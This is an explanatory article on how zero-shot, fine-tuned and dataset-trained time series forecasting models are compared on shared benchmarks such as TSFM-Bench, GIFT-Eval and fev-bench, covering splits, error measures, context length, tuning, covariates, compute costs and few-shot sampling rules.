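# Comparing zero-shot, fine-tuned and full-shot forecasting models on shared benchmarks: fair protocols and what the rankings mean

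## The models being compared and the benchmarks they share

Time series forecasting predicts future values of a quantity from past values recorded at regular intervals. Grid operators use it to plan electricity supply, and retailers use it to decide how much stock to order. For most of the field's history, analysts fitted a model's parameters, the numbers that can be adjusted, on the same series the model would later forecast, and they fitted the model again for each new dataset. Such dataset-trained models include exponential smoothing, a statistical method that weights recent observations more heavily than old ones, and PatchTST, a neural network that cuts a series into short segments before processing them.

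A pretrained model, also called a time series foundation model, can skip that fit. Its developers train it once on a large collection of series from many fields, and users then apply the same parameters to their own series. Chronos from Amazon and TimesFM from Google are well-known examples. Pretrained models vary widely in size and in the amount of data used to train them. *TSFM-Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) lists TimesFM at 200 million parameters and 100 billion pretraining data points, and TTM, a compact model from IBM, at 0.8 million parameters and 0.244 billion points.

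A benchmark is a fixed set of forecasting problems with rules for scoring the answers. Shared benchmarks now rank three kinds of models in the same tables: pretrained models, pretrained models trained further on the dataset being forecast, and models trained only on that dataset. The meaning of a ranking depends on the scoring rules, which differ more than one would expect from the similar-looking tables.

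### What a forecasting task consists of

Suppose a utility has a client's hourly electricity consumption up to midnight and wants a forecast for the next seven days. The record up to midnight is the history. The model usually reads only the most recent stretch of it, perhaps 512 hours, which is the context (many papers write "lookback"). The 168 hours to come are the horizon. Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT-EVAL*, write the problem as estimating

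$$p(Y_{t:t+h} \mid Y_{t-l:t},\, Z_{t-l:t+h}),$$

the distribution of the next $h$ values of the target $Y$, given its last $l$ values and the covariates $Z$. A covariate is another variable that helps the forecast, such as price or temperature. The subscript of $Z$ runs past the present moment $t$ because some covariates are known in advance. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, sort them on this basis. A shop's location never changes, a temperature reading exists only up to the moment of forecasting, and a promotion is in the calendar weeks ahead.

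Shchur and colleagues use "task" to mean a dataset together with a horizon, the dates from which forecasts start, the target and covariate columns, and the error measure, so one dataset can yield many tasks. A task is univariate if it has one target variable and multivariate if it has several related ones, such as the oil temperature of an electricity transformer and the loads on it.

A fair test of a model needs values that played no part in fitting it, so forecasting benchmarks split each series by date. Developers train the model on the earliest part, use the next part for validation, which means choosing settings and deciding when to stop training, and test on the latest part. A random split, common elsewhere in machine learning, would let a model train on the hours either side of the one it has to predict. *Informer* (2020), which introduced the widely used electricity transformer data,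 used 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing.

A forecast from a single date is weak evidence of a model's accuracy, so evaluators use rolling windows. The model forecasts from a cutoff date, the evaluator records the error and moves the cutoff forward, and the model forecasts again with the newly revealed values in its context. *Informer* moved the window one step at a time, while Aksu and colleagues lay the windows end to end. For four 30-day months of hourly data (2,880 values) and a 96-hour horizon, one-step moves give 2,785 windows and end-to-end windows give 30. Neighbouring one-step windows share 95 of their 96 target values, so the 2,785 windows provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

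### Zero-shot, few-shot, fine-tuned and full-shot

These terms describe what happens to a model's parameters before the test, and which data cause the change.

A zero-shot forecast uses a pretrained model with its parameters exactly as its developers released them. The model is not fitted to the dataset's training part, but it does read the target's own history. When it forecasts the client's next week, its input includes several hundred hours of that client's consumption, which show the daily cycle and the usual level. At the first test window, this context comes from before the test period. At later windows, it also includes test values that have since become past. Because the model has this history, zero-shot results give no direct evidence about a newly opened shop or a newly launched product with no record. Shchur and colleagues, for instance, require at least $2H+1$ past observations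 before the first window, where $H$ is the horizon, so a daily retail task with a 30-day horizon needs at least 61 days of sales.

A few-shot model trains on a small stated share of the training part. Li and colleagues use 5% by default, plus the full validation part. For a dataset split 6:2:2, that is 3% of the data for training and 20% for validation, so the procedure uses much more of the dataset than the 5% label suggests. The label also doesn't specify which 5% is used. Li and colleagues sample windows, each consisting of a context and the horizon after it, evenly across the training period. On one dataset, a pretrained model called Timer had a mean squared error of 0.286 with this sampling, against 0.536 when the windows all came from the start of the period. Part of the reason may be that evenly sampled windows cover more of the period. If windows start one step apart and every twentieth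 is sampled, windows several hundred steps long will together cover nearly every hour of the training part, even though they are only 5% of the windows.

A full-shot model trains on a dataset's whole training split. Neural networks trained on that dataset are normally full-shot, and pretrained models can be too.

A fine-tuned model starts from pretrained parameters and is trained further on the dataset's training part. It is also few-shot if it uses only a small share of that part, such as 5%, and full-shot if it uses all of it. PatchTST trained from random starting parameters on the entire training part is full-shot but not fine-tuned.

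The contrast between "trained" and "untrained" is less sharp for classical statistical models than for neural networks. Aksu and colleagues describe classical models as working directly from the historical data, with no separate training phase. Exponential smoothing estimates a handful of parameters from the past of each series and then extrapolates. A zero-shot model may use the same past data without changing its millions of parameters, so both forecasts draw on the client's earlier consumption.

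Li and colleagues also test forecasting models built on large language models, which were pretrained on text. Most of these models need fine-tuning on time series before they forecast well, so the zero-shot comparison in *TSFM-Bench* covers only models pretrained on time series.

### Error measures

The oldest of the shared benchmarks score models by mean squared error on standardised data. The evaluator first rescales each variable with its mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, which standard practice takes from the training part, and then averages the squared errors over the horizon:

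$$z_t=\frac{y_t-\mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}(z_t-\hat z_t)^2 .$$

Here $y_t$ is the actual value, $\hat z_t$ is the forecast on the rescaled data and $T$ is the last step of the history. *Informer* also averages this over variables and windows. *TCCT* (2021), an early follow-up on the same transformer data, states that the rescaling applies in training, validation and testing. If a temperature has a standard deviation of 5 degrees and every forecast misses by 2.5, the standardised error is 0.5 and the MSE is 0.25. Rescaling stops variables with large values from dominating the average. However, readers need $\sigma$ to convert a published 0.25 back into degrees or kilowatt-hours, and comparing 0.25 on one dataset with 0.40 on another gives little indication of which was harder to forecast in practical terms.

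Mean absolute scaled error, MASE, uses a simple forecast as its yardstick. That forecast is the seasonal naive, which repeats the last observed season: for hourly data with a daily cycle, tomorrow at nine is today at nine. For a single series with a season of $m$ steps,

$$\mathrm{MASE}=\frac{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=T+1}^{T+H}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

Suppose a series has the history 10, 12, 11, 13, 12 and no seasonal cycle, so $m=1$. Consecutive values differ by 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the naive error is the mean of these, 1.5. A model whose next two forecasts miss by 1 and 2 also has a mean error of 1.5, so its MASE is 1.0.

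This model may not have tied with the naive forecast, even though it scored 1.0, because the denominator comes from the history and not from the two test steps. The naive forecast for those steps is 12 and 12, so it would have scored 0 if the series had stayed at 12. The denominator also causes problems when it approaches zero, as it can for a product that sells on only a few days a year. Shchur and colleagues checked that this does not happen in their tasks. They also point out that scores can disagree because a new version of pandas, a common data-handling library, can change the frequency that software infers for a series, and with it $m$ and every MASE score.

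MSE and MASE both judge a single predicted value per step. Many users want a range. A model can supply one as quantile forecasts, where the 0.9 quantile is the level that the actual value should stay below nine times in ten. The quantile loss at level $q$ is

$$L_q=\begin{cases}2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the forecast is too low,}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the forecast is too high.}\end{cases}$$

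If demand turns out to be 100, a 0.9-quantile forecast of 90 has a loss of 18 and a forecast of 110 has a loss of 2. The loss thus penalizes a high quantile forecast more for being too low than for being too high. At $q=0.5$, the loss equals the absolute error.

Benchmarks compute this loss at the nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9 but scale it differently. Aksu and colleagues divide the summed loss by the sum of the actual values, which gives large series more weight. They then average over the nine levels to approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a standard measure for whole distributions. Shchur and colleagues divide each series' loss by that series' naive error, as in MASE, so small series count as much as large ones.

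The choice of error measure can determine which of two closely matched models ranks higher. Squared error rewards forecasts of the mean, while absolute error rewards forecasts of the median, and the two differ noticeably in skewed data such as daily sales. The measure can also change within one benchmark. The 2024 GIFT-Eval paper scored single-value forecasts by mean absolute percentage error, which becomes very large when actual values are near zero. The file history of Hugging Face's *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard shows a later switch to mean absolute scaled error (MASE), so single-value forecast scores in the paper and on the later leaderboard are on different scales.

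### The main shared benchmarks

| Benchmark | Contents | Horizons | Testing | Tasks with covariates | Main error measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon set | 7 core datasets | 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps | Last 20% of the data used | 0 | MSE and mean absolute error, standardised |
| Monash archive | 42 datasets | Short | No shared evaluation code | 0 | MASE |
| TSFM-Bench | 21 datasets | 24 to 60 steps, or 96 to 720 | Last 20% of the data used | 0 | MSE and mean absolute error |
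| GIFT-Eval | 23 datasets, 97 configurations | 6 to 900 steps | Final 10% of each dataset | 0 | CRPS, and MASE on the leaderboard |
| fev-bench | 96 datasets, 100 tasks | One per task | 1 to 20 rolling windows | 46 | Scaled quantile loss and MASE |

The long-horizon set grew out of *Informer* and the papers that followed it. Four of its seven core datasets are the ETT (electricity transformer temperature) sets, which record oil temperature and six measures of load from transformers in China. Electricity holds the hourly consumption of 321 clients from 2012 to 2014. Traffic holds road occupancy from 862 sensors on San Francisco Bay Area freeways in 2015 and 2016. Weather holds 21 measurements, such as humidity and air pressure, taken every ten minutes in 2020. *Markovian Linguistic-Temporal Bridge* (2025) sets out the usual split, which is 6:2:2 for ETT and 7:1:2 for the rest, in chronological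 order. Some papers add exchange rates and influenza cases, which brings the count given by Shchur and colleagues to nine datasets and 36 tasks.

Four of the seven datasets are from ETT, and *TCCT* notes that the two 15-minute versions come from the same sources as the two hourly ones. More than half of the list therefore describes two places in China at two sampling rates, and a model that happens to suit those electricity transformers can collect up to four wins. Shchur and colleagues cite a wider criticism by Hewamalage and colleagues, that the set over-represents similar datasets and is used in unrealistic tests. The fixed horizons are one example of unrealistic testing. Ninety-six steps is four days on hourly ETT data, one day on the 15-minute version and sixteen hours on Weather, and the choice doesn't reflect how far ahead anyone needs to plan.

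Papers also disagree about what the datasets are. In *Decomposing the Time Series Forecasting Pipeline* (2025), Weather comes from a single station at a Max Planck institute in Jena, Germany. *Exploring the Effectiveness and Interpretability of Texts in LLM-based Time Series Models* (2025) describes the dataset's 21 measurements as 21 German stations. *Informer* used a different dataset with the same name, made up of hourly records from nearly 1,600 places in the United States between 2010 and 2013. That older description still appears alongside the newer horizons and splits, for example in *Neuralized Multi-Wavelet Decomposition for Time Series Classification and Forecasting* (2026). A reader who copies a Weather score from one paper into a table from another needs to check which data produced it.

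The same goes for the split. The ETT recordings run from July 2016 to late June 2018, almost 24 months, but the conventional 12/4/4 split uses only the first 20. Li and colleagues list 14,400 hourly time steps, which is exactly 20 months of 30 days. *A Review of the Long Horizon Forecasting Problem in Time Series Analysis* (2025) instead trained on 16 months of one ETT dataset and kept 4 for validation and 4 for testing. Its models had a third more training data and were tested on the last four months of the recording, which the conventional split leaves out.

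The Monash archive, which Godahewa and colleagues published in 2021, is much broader. It covers seven domains and sampling rates from seconds to years, although Shchur and colleagues count no tasks in it that are multivariate or include covariates. They also class it as a collection of datasets without evaluation software, so two users can report results on the same Monash dataset with different horizons or cutoff dates. Developers of pretrained models use the archive heavily for training data, which makes it less suitable for testing those models.

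*TSFM-Bench* was built to compare the training regimes. Its 21 multivariate datasets come from ten domains. They include all seven datasets from the long-horizon set, and the additions include solar and wind power, air quality, stock prices and web traffic. The smallest dataset has 728 monthly time steps, and the largest has 57,600 time steps. Long datasets keep the usual horizons of 96 to 720 steps, while short ones use 24 to 60. Li and colleagues use the same code to split, load and rescale the data for every model. They also keep the last incomplete batch of test windows, which earlier software discarded, making the test data depend on the batch size.

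The research arm of the software company Salesforce created GIFT-Eval. Each of its 97 configurations combines a dataset, a sampling frequency and a horizon, such as electricity data at 15-minute intervals with a short horizon. Where a dataset has medium and long horizons, these are 10 and 15 times the short one, so a short horizon of 48 steps becomes 480 and 720. The final 10% of each dataset is for testing, and the last window before it is for validation when tuning neural networks. Aksu and colleagues count 23 datasets with 144,000 series. Shchur and colleagues count 55 datasets, apparently because they treat each sampling frequency as a separate dataset. On either count, many of the configurations use the same recordings at a different frequency or horizon, so the same models will tend to do well on them. GIFT-Eval also supplies a separate pretraining collection of 88 datasets and about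 230 billion data points, which its makers kept free of overlap with the test data.

Shchur and colleagues designed fev-bench partly in reaction to this repetition. Each dataset appears with only one horizon, chosen to match a plausible need, such as 168 steps for hourly energy demand or 30 for daily retail sales. Datasets with fewer than 10 series get up to 20 test windows, those with 10 to 2,000 series get up to 10, and larger ones get one. The biggest difference from the other four benchmarks is that 46 of the tasks include covariates. For example, fev-bench restores the covariates of M5 and Rossmann, two retail forecasting competitions whose data earlier collections had reduced to sales figures. On the other four benchmarks, a model gains no advantage from being able to use covariates such as a promotion calendar.

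These collections overlap. GIFT-Eval includes the ETT data from *Informer*, the Jena weather data from the long-horizon set and a selection of series from Monash. fev-bench draws on both Monash and GIFT-Eval, although earlier tests of pretrained models made little or no use of 40 of its 96 datasets. When a model does well on two benchmarks, some of the agreement may come from the same series appearing in both.

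### What a GIFT-Eval submission declares

Developers add models to the GIFT-Eval leaderboard by submitting a results file and a short configuration file. The instructions in Salesforce AI Research's *GIFT-EVAL* repository ask them to declare one of six model types:

- statistical, for classical models such as ARIMA and exponential smoothing
- deep-learning, for neural networks that start from scratch
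- agentic, for multi-step systems in which agents or language models reason about, generate or select forecasts
- pretrained, for models trained once on large-scale data and applied unchanged to each dataset
- fine-tuned, for pretrained models adapted separately to each dataset
- zero-shot, for pretrained models that meet two further conditions.

A model counts as zero-shot only if its pretraining data included no GIFT-Eval test data and nothing from the training part of any GIFT-Eval dataset. At forecasting time, "pretrained" and "zero-shot" models both forecast from the context without changing any parameters.

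A developer may add the GIFT-Eval training parts to a pretraining collection, leave out the test parts, and truthfully answer "No" in the separate field for test-data leakage. The model then belongs under "pretrained". Like a zero-shot model, it has one set of parameters for all datasets, but those parameters were trained on earlier years of the series it will forecast. Comparing it with PatchTST is therefore weak evidence of how well pretrained models forecast unfamiliar data.

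Salesforce AI Research introduced the leaderboard's zero-shot label on 25 August 2025, and earlier uses of the term are looser. Aksu and colleagues called their 2024 evaluation of public pretrained models zero-shot, while warning that the pretraining data of TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai (Salesforce's own model) partly overlapped with the benchmark. They used the term to describe how the models were evaluated, whereas the leaderboard label also covers what the submitter declares about the pretraining data.

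The agentic label, which dates from the same month, covers entries that are not single models. CastStar, a submission from USTC-AGI, draws on a pool of six pretrained models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. Its position reflects the combined system's performance on the 97 configurations and cannot be credited to any one of the six. The "fine-tuned" label is imprecise because the configuration file has no field for the share of the training part that a model used. A model adapted on 5% of each dataset would carry the same label as one adapted on all of it.

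## What each model is given: history, covariates, tuning and computing time

Two models in the same table have rarely had the same preparation. One may have learned from billions of values in other series, and another may have trained for hours on the dataset being forecast. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on what the reader wants to learn from it.

### Three questions that need different rules

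When a retailer is choosing which forecasting model to deploy, every candidate should have access to the data the retailer would have when forecasting, including the full sales history and the promotion calendar. Every candidate should also meet the same deadline on hardware the retailer can afford. Everything else may differ. If one model can use 16,000 past values and another only 512, limiting both to 512 makes the test less useful, because the retailer would not impose that limit.

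A researcher may instead ask which method learns most from the same data. Each method must then have the same training windows, validation data and number of settings tried. Pretraining complicates this comparison because it can count as part of the method or as extra data. One way to isolate its effect is to train the same architecture twice, once from its pretrained parameters and once from random ones. Li and colleagues did this with 5% of the training windows. On ETTh2, one of the hourly transformer datasets, Chronos had a mean squared error of 0.292 when trained from pretrained parameters and 0.371 from random ones. On Weather, the pretrained model Moment had an error of 0.182 either way.

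Asking which architecture is better is the most demanding comparison, because pretraining data, task data and training budget must all be equal so that only the network design differs. Public pretrained models are far from meeting this condition. Those in TSFM-Bench were pretrained on between 0.035 billion data points (UniTS) and 231 billion (Moirai), a 6,600-fold range, so if Moirai outperforms UniTS, the cause could be the design or the data. GIFT-Eval's pretraining collection makes an equal test possible, and Salesforce AI Research retrained Moirai on it. However, TimesFM and Chronos were evaluated alongside it using the parameters their developers had released.

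The table shows what models typically receive under each training regime, with examples from the benchmarks.

| Resource | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Dataset-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 0.035 to 231 billion points in TSFM-Bench | Same as zero-shot | None |
| Task data for fitting parameters | None | A small share (few-shot) or the whole training part (full-shot) | Usually the whole training part |
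| Context | Maximum of 2,048 to 16,000 steps for most models in fev-bench | Depends on the pretrained model | Up to 512 steps in TSFM-Bench; 1,000 for statistical models in fev-bench |
| Covariates | Used by 2 of 9 pretrained models in fev-bench | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Tuning trials on the task | Usually none | One fixed recipe in TSFM-Bench | 15 per configuration for neural networks in GIFT-Eval |
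| Computing on the task | Forecasting only | Training and forecasting | Training and forecasting |

### Context length

Benchmark designers can give every model the same context length or let each model use the length that suits it. Any common length favours the models designed for it. With hourly data, a context of 512 steps covers about three weeks, which is enough to show daily and weekly cycles but not an annual one.

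Shchur and colleagues let most pretrained models use contexts from 2,048 steps for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt to 16,000 for TimesFM-2.5, or about 22 months of hourly data. They cut the statistical models' history to 1,000 steps to save time, and limited the season length to 200 steps. On the 13 tasks with data every minute or every five minutes, one day is 1,440 or 288 steps, so exponential smoothing and ARIMA could not fit a daily cycle. This probably lowers the statistical models' scores on those tasks.

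Shchur and colleagues also ran Chronos-2 with cross-learning, a setting that lets the model draw on other series in the same batch. A user with only one series, unlike a retailer with thousands of products, cannot benefit from this setting. Several people, including Shchur, worked on both Chronos-2 and fev-bench, so outsiders should know about this choice when they read the results. Similarly, in GIFT-Eval, Salesforce AI Research tried four context lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 steps, for its own Moirai but kept another pretrained model at 512.

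In TSFM-Bench, Li and colleagues ran each model with contexts of 96, 336 and 512 steps on the long datasets and 36 and 104 steps on the short ones, then reported the best result for each horizon. They do not mention using validation data to choose the context length, so the reported figure appears to be the lowest test error. If so, they chose the context length using the same test data they used to score the model.

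The resulting bias is larger for models whose error varies more between contexts. If three context lengths were equally good and their measured errors differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the lowest of the three would on average be 0.85 standard deviations below the true error. In zero-shot tests on ETTh1, another hourly transformer dataset, Li and colleagues found that Moirai improved steadily as they lengthened the context from 96 to 2,000 steps, while other models had unstable results and sometimes became much worse. The best-of-three rule therefore hides this instability, and the 512-step limit withholds history that Moirai could use.

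A user has to choose the context length before the future values are known. The benchmark could reproduce this by choosing the length on the validation data and scoring only that choice on the test data. A zero-shot model tuned this way keeps its original parameters but uses some task data to choose a setting, which should be reported in the results table.

Even a small change in the context can greatly change a forecast. *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows three consecutive Moirai forecasts on data from Huawei's cloud service. The forecasts from time steps 7,129 and 7,131 are reasonable, but the one from step 7,130 is chaotic, even though its context is nearly identical. One example does not show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test from many dates.

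### Tuning rules and time limits

For GIFT-Eval, Salesforce AI Research tuned the neural networks trained on each dataset by trying 15 settings per network on each of the 97 configurations, or 1,455 trials per architecture. It kept the setting that did best on the final window of the training data. That window is only as long as the forecast horizon, so a 48-step horizon leaves 48 values per series for comparing the 15 settings. This is plenty for a dataset with thousands of series, but the Jena weather data come from one station, so a few unusual days could lead to the wrong choice.

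Li and colleagues used the same training recipe for all models: an initial learning rate of 0.0001, at most 20 passes through the data, and an early stop if validation results failed to improve three times. The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each update. A small linear model starting from random parameters may well need a different rate from a large pretrained network that needs only light adjustment, so using the same settings can leave some models less well tuned than others. TimesFM's error on Electricity rose from 0.155 zero-shot to 0.235 after fine-tuning on 5% of the training windows. Li and colleagues suggest that single datasets are too narrow for fine-tuning large models well, but the recipe may also have been unsuitable, and their experiment does not separate the two explanations.

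Benchmarks also differ in how often they retrain models. For fev-bench, Shchur and colleagues refitted three neural networks, including PatchTST, at every test window, so each forecast came from a model trained on the latest data. The usual long-horizon protocol trains a network only once. The Electricity test set covers about 219 days and comes after the validation set, so by the end of testing even the newest training data are almost 11 months old. The network still reads recent values as context, but its parameters cannot adapt to a lasting change in consumption. A business that retrains every month would learn more from the fev-bench procedure.

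The training setup in TSFM-Bench starts with batches of 64 and halves the size when a model runs out of memory, so Li and colleagues were right to keep the last incomplete batch of test windows. An hourly electricity transformer dataset has 2,785 one-step windows, which leaves 33 over with batches of 64 and one over with batches of 32. Dropping the remainder would have meant testing large and small models on different data.

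Time limits can also remove results from a table. Li and colleagues stopped training at ten hours and printed a dash for any model that needed longer. In the 5% tests, Time-LLM, which adapts a language model to forecasting, has no result on Electricity, Traffic or Solar, all of which have more than 100 variables. In the full-shot tests, they left out some pretrained models altogether because training would have taken too long. Averaging each model's results over the datasets it completed would compare models on different problems. Shchur and colleagues allowed six hours per task and, when a model failed, used the seasonal naive forecast's score in its place. This suits the deployment question, since a company whose main model misses the deadline would probably use something simple. It gives little information about how accurate the slow model would have been on a faster machine.

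### Covariates

Shchur and colleagues tested how much covariates help by running two pretrained models with and without them. They used the 42 fev-bench tasks whose covariates change over time, leaving out four that have only fixed attributes. Skill scores here measure the average reduction in quantile loss compared with the seasonal naive forecast.

| Model | Skill with covariates | Skill without covariates | Reduction in error from covariates |
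|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 47.0% | 40.9% | 10.3% |
| TabPFN-TS | 42.5% | 34.1% | 12.7% |

The last column gives the relative change in error when covariates are added. Chronos-2's error was 59.1% of the seasonal naive error without covariates and 53.0% with them, a relative reduction of 10.3%.

The gain for TabPFN-TS probably comes from at most 30 of the 42 tasks, because Shchur and colleagues gave it only covariates known in advance, such as planned promotions, and the other 12 tasks have none. If its forecasts on those 12 were the same in both runs, its error on the other 30 fell by about 17% on average. Forecasting related targets together had little effect by comparison. On 35 multivariate tasks, it raised Chronos-2's skill from 54.4% to 55.0% and that of Toto, a pretrained model from the monitoring company Datadog, from 54.1% to 54.7%.

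The test may overstate how much covariates help in practice. The European electricity load and air quality tasks treat weather as known in advance, and the values appear to be the actual weather for the forecast period. A grid operator planning next week has only a weather forecast, which contains errors. Promotions and public holidays do not have this problem because they are scheduled in advance.

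A model that accepts covariates may still use them badly. *Foundations without Fundamentals* describes simple tests in which near-perfect forecasts should be easy, including some where one variable moves before the target and so reveals its future values. Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often forecast poorly on these tests zero-shot. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 improved its forecasts on specific tasks but made them worse elsewhere.

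Seven of the nine pretrained models in fev-bench ignore covariates. Scoring them without covariates is fair when the goal is to choose a model to deploy, because a user would face the same limitation. It is not fair when the goal is to compare architectures, so the two models that use covariates should also be scored using only the target's history.

### Computing time and the cost of pretraining

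Chronos-2 took a median of 0.8 seconds per 100 series in fev-bench. TFT, a neural network that trains on each dataset, took 828.8 seconds. Both figures include everything the user has to run, which for TFT includes training.

Part of this thousandfold gap comes from how Shchur and colleagues measured it. Shchur and colleagues ran the pretrained models on a graphics processor (GPU), but ran the statistical models and those trained across a dataset's series, which presumably include TFT, on machines without one. They also converted each runtime into a figure for 100 series and a single test window. This works well for a zero-shot model, whose running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of series, but training time often does not grow this way. If a network needs ten minutes to train for one window, the conversion gives 60,000 seconds per 100 series when the dataset has one series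 and 60 seconds when it has 1,000. About a third of fev-bench tasks have a single series, though taking a median limits their influence.

Whether a model is pretrained also predicts its speed less well than the comparison with TFT suggests. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees and trains on each dataset, took 3.0 seconds, while the pretrained TabPFN-TS took 109.4 seconds. A user with a strict deadline therefore needs to know the speed of the individual model.

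TSFM-Bench's runtime comparison has a different imbalance, because Li and colleagues timed the pretrained models training on 5% of ETTh2 and the dataset-trained models training on all of it. The pretrained models ROSE and TTM were faster and more accurate than most of the other models, but they processed about a twentieth as many windows as the dataset-trained models.

None of these timings includes pretraining. This is reasonable for a user who downloads a free model, since someone else has already paid for pretraining and further use does not add to that cost. If pretraining is counted, each dataset's share depends on how many datasets the model is applied to. For example, if pretraining took 10,000 GPU hours, the share would be six minutes with 100,000 datasets and 100 hours with 100 datasets.

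The computation used in pretraining does matter to a company deciding whether to pretrain its own model, and to anyone comparing how efficiently methods use computing resources. Li and colleagues call the amount prohibitive and urge researchers to weigh it against accuracy. Model size also matters to users who download a pretrained model. Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025), in *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, found that fine-tuned pretrained models did not consistently beat smaller dedicated models by enough to justify their extra parameters and memory. A benchmark could report the computation for pretraining, tuning and forecasting separately, so that readers could add up the stages they would run themselves.

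### How strong are the dataset-trained models?

A pretrained model can win because it is good or because its opponents are weak. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, note that most developers of the time series models they examined had made a full comparison with only one linear baseline, DLinear. Xu and colleagues therefore built a stronger opponent from linear autoregression, a very old method that forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of past values:

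$$\hat y_t=c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\phi_i\,y_{t-i}.$$

The Auto-AR procedure first uses a statistical test to decide whether to model the values or the changes between them. It then chooses the number of past values, $p$, with a criterion that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters, and fits a single set of weights to all the variables in the dataset together. With $p=512$, the model has 513 parameters.

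Xu and colleagues compared it with pretrained models on the seven core long-horizon datasets at four horizons each, measuring error by root mean squared error, the square root of MSE. A selection of the results shows how close the leading models were.

| Model | Parameters | Training on the task | Average error | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTM (larger version) | 5 million | Fine-tuned | 0.538 | 2.21 |
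| Moment | 385 million | Fine-tuned | 0.550 | 5.14 |
| Auto-AR | 513 | Full-shot | 0.551 | 5.45 |
| Autoregression, untuned | 513 | Full-shot | 0.556 | 6.57 |
| DLinear | 700,000 | Full-shot | 0.567 | 8.13 |
| TimesFM | 200 million | Zero-shot | 0.574 | 7.38 |
| Auto-ARIMA | 10 | Fitted to the dataset | 0.896 | 12.82 |

Auto-ARIMA is the usual automated version of the same family of methods, and its average error is more than 60% higher than Auto-AR's. Xu and colleagues trace much of the difference to the number of past values each method uses. Most Auto-ARIMA software considers about five by default, which on hourly data does not reach back to the same hour on the previous day. Earlier researchers who used Auto-ARIMA as their classical baseline were therefore using a weak one.

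The table does not fully support the claim in Xu and colleagues' introduction that tuned autoregression (Auto-AR) matches or outperforms every open-source pretrained model for time series. TTM's average error was 2.4% lower than Auto-AR's, and its average rank was much better. The comparison with TimesFM is also unequal, because Auto-AR trained on the whole training part and TimesFM received only its context. Xu and colleagues ran a more equal test by fitting a shorter autoregression on just the 512 past values that a zero-shot model receives. At shorter horizons, it was competitive with all the pretrained models except Toto, which was not publicly available at the time. This is good evidence that a simple fit to the context could achieve some of the accuracy of early zero-shot models.

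Two other works point in the same direction. *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?* presents PCA+Linear, which uses principal component analysis to summarise each context in a few numbers and then trains a linear layer on each dataset to turn them into a forecast. If $x$ holds the context values, the columns of $P$ are the main patterns and $W$ is the linear layer, the forecast is

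$$\hat y = W P^{\top}x .$$

With a 512-step context, a 96-step horizon and, for example, 32 patterns, $W$ has 3,072 weights, while a direct linear map from context to forecast would need 49,152. PCA+Linear was competitive with leading pretrained models. Its linear layer trains on each dataset, so the result bears on whether users need zero-shot forecasting at all and does not show that PCA+Linear is a better zero-shot model. In *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, carefully tuned linear regression outperformed Chronos Base and iTransformer, a neural network that trains on each dataset.

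Newer pretrained models are more accurate than earlier ones. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares three zero-shot models in a snapshot of GIFT-Eval results, and each had a lower quantile loss than every statistical and neural baseline listed. But fev-bench and the original GIFT-Eval evaluation both lack a tuned linear regression with a long context, so beating all the listed baselines doesn't show that a model would beat such a regression. The linear results above don't show that one would keep up with Chronos-2 or TimesFM-2.5 either. Adding one to the leaderboards would take little computing time. Xu and colleagues found that the whole Auto-AR procedure, including tuning, was 3.5 times faster than fine-tuning any of the pretrained models once.

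A reasonable objection to tuning is that many users have no forecasting specialist and want to know how well a model works when they simply install and run it. A baseline that needs weeks of expert work is irrelevant to them, even if it ranks first. Shchur and colleagues make a similar point when they credit zero-shot models with lowering the barrier to entry, and they keep most of the pretrained models' settings at their defaults.

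The objection is valid for manual tuning but does not excuse weak baselines. Auto-AR makes its choices automatically, and the untuned autoregression in the table started with a long context, which was enough to keep its error less than 1% higher. A comparison of default settings should include good defaults on both sides. A pretrained model's defaults also come from its developers' experiments, which users never see and benchmarks do not count as tuning trials.

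## How the amount of task data changes the result

### What "5% of the data" leaves open

A label such as "5% few-shot" gives an amount of data without identifying the data. Li and colleagues compared six ways of choosing the 5% on ETTm1, one of the 15-minute transformer datasets. These are the mean squared errors of Timer and TTM for 96-step forecasts:

| Which 5% | Timer | TTM |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced windows | 0.286 | 0.303 |
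| Random windows | 0.288 | 0.311 |
| Latest windows | 0.334 | 0.310 |
| Latest time steps | 0.340 | 0.318 |
| Earliest windows | 0.536 | 0.344 |
| Earliest time steps | 0.598 | 0.366 |

Timer beats TTM in the first two rows and loses in the other four, so the sampling rule decides which model ranks higher.

The six rules give the models data from very different parts of the year. The training part of ETTm1 has 34,560 time steps, or 360 days. The earliest 5% of the time steps cover 18 days in July 2016, and the test period begins about 15 months later. If each window has a 512-step context and a 96-step horizon, the earliest 5% of the windows cover about 24 days. Evenly spaced windows of the same size cover all 360 days.

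These rules also fit different situations. Using only the latest time steps fits a utility that installed a meter 18 days ago and has no earlier data. Using evenly spaced windows fits a utility that has a full year of records and wants to shorten training. TSFM-Bench samples evenly by default, so its few-shot results mostly apply to shortening training and less to scarce data. On ETTm1, the validation part adds another 120 days of data, which the utility with the new meter would not have.

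Model developers have also made different choices. According to Li and colleagues, Timer's original experiments used evenly spaced windows and a 672-step context, while Time-LLM's used the earliest windows and a 512-step context. A table that copies "5%" scores from the two papers would therefore compare models trained on different parts of the year. A full specification has to state the period, whether the percentage counts windows or time steps, the context length, and how much validation data the model uses.

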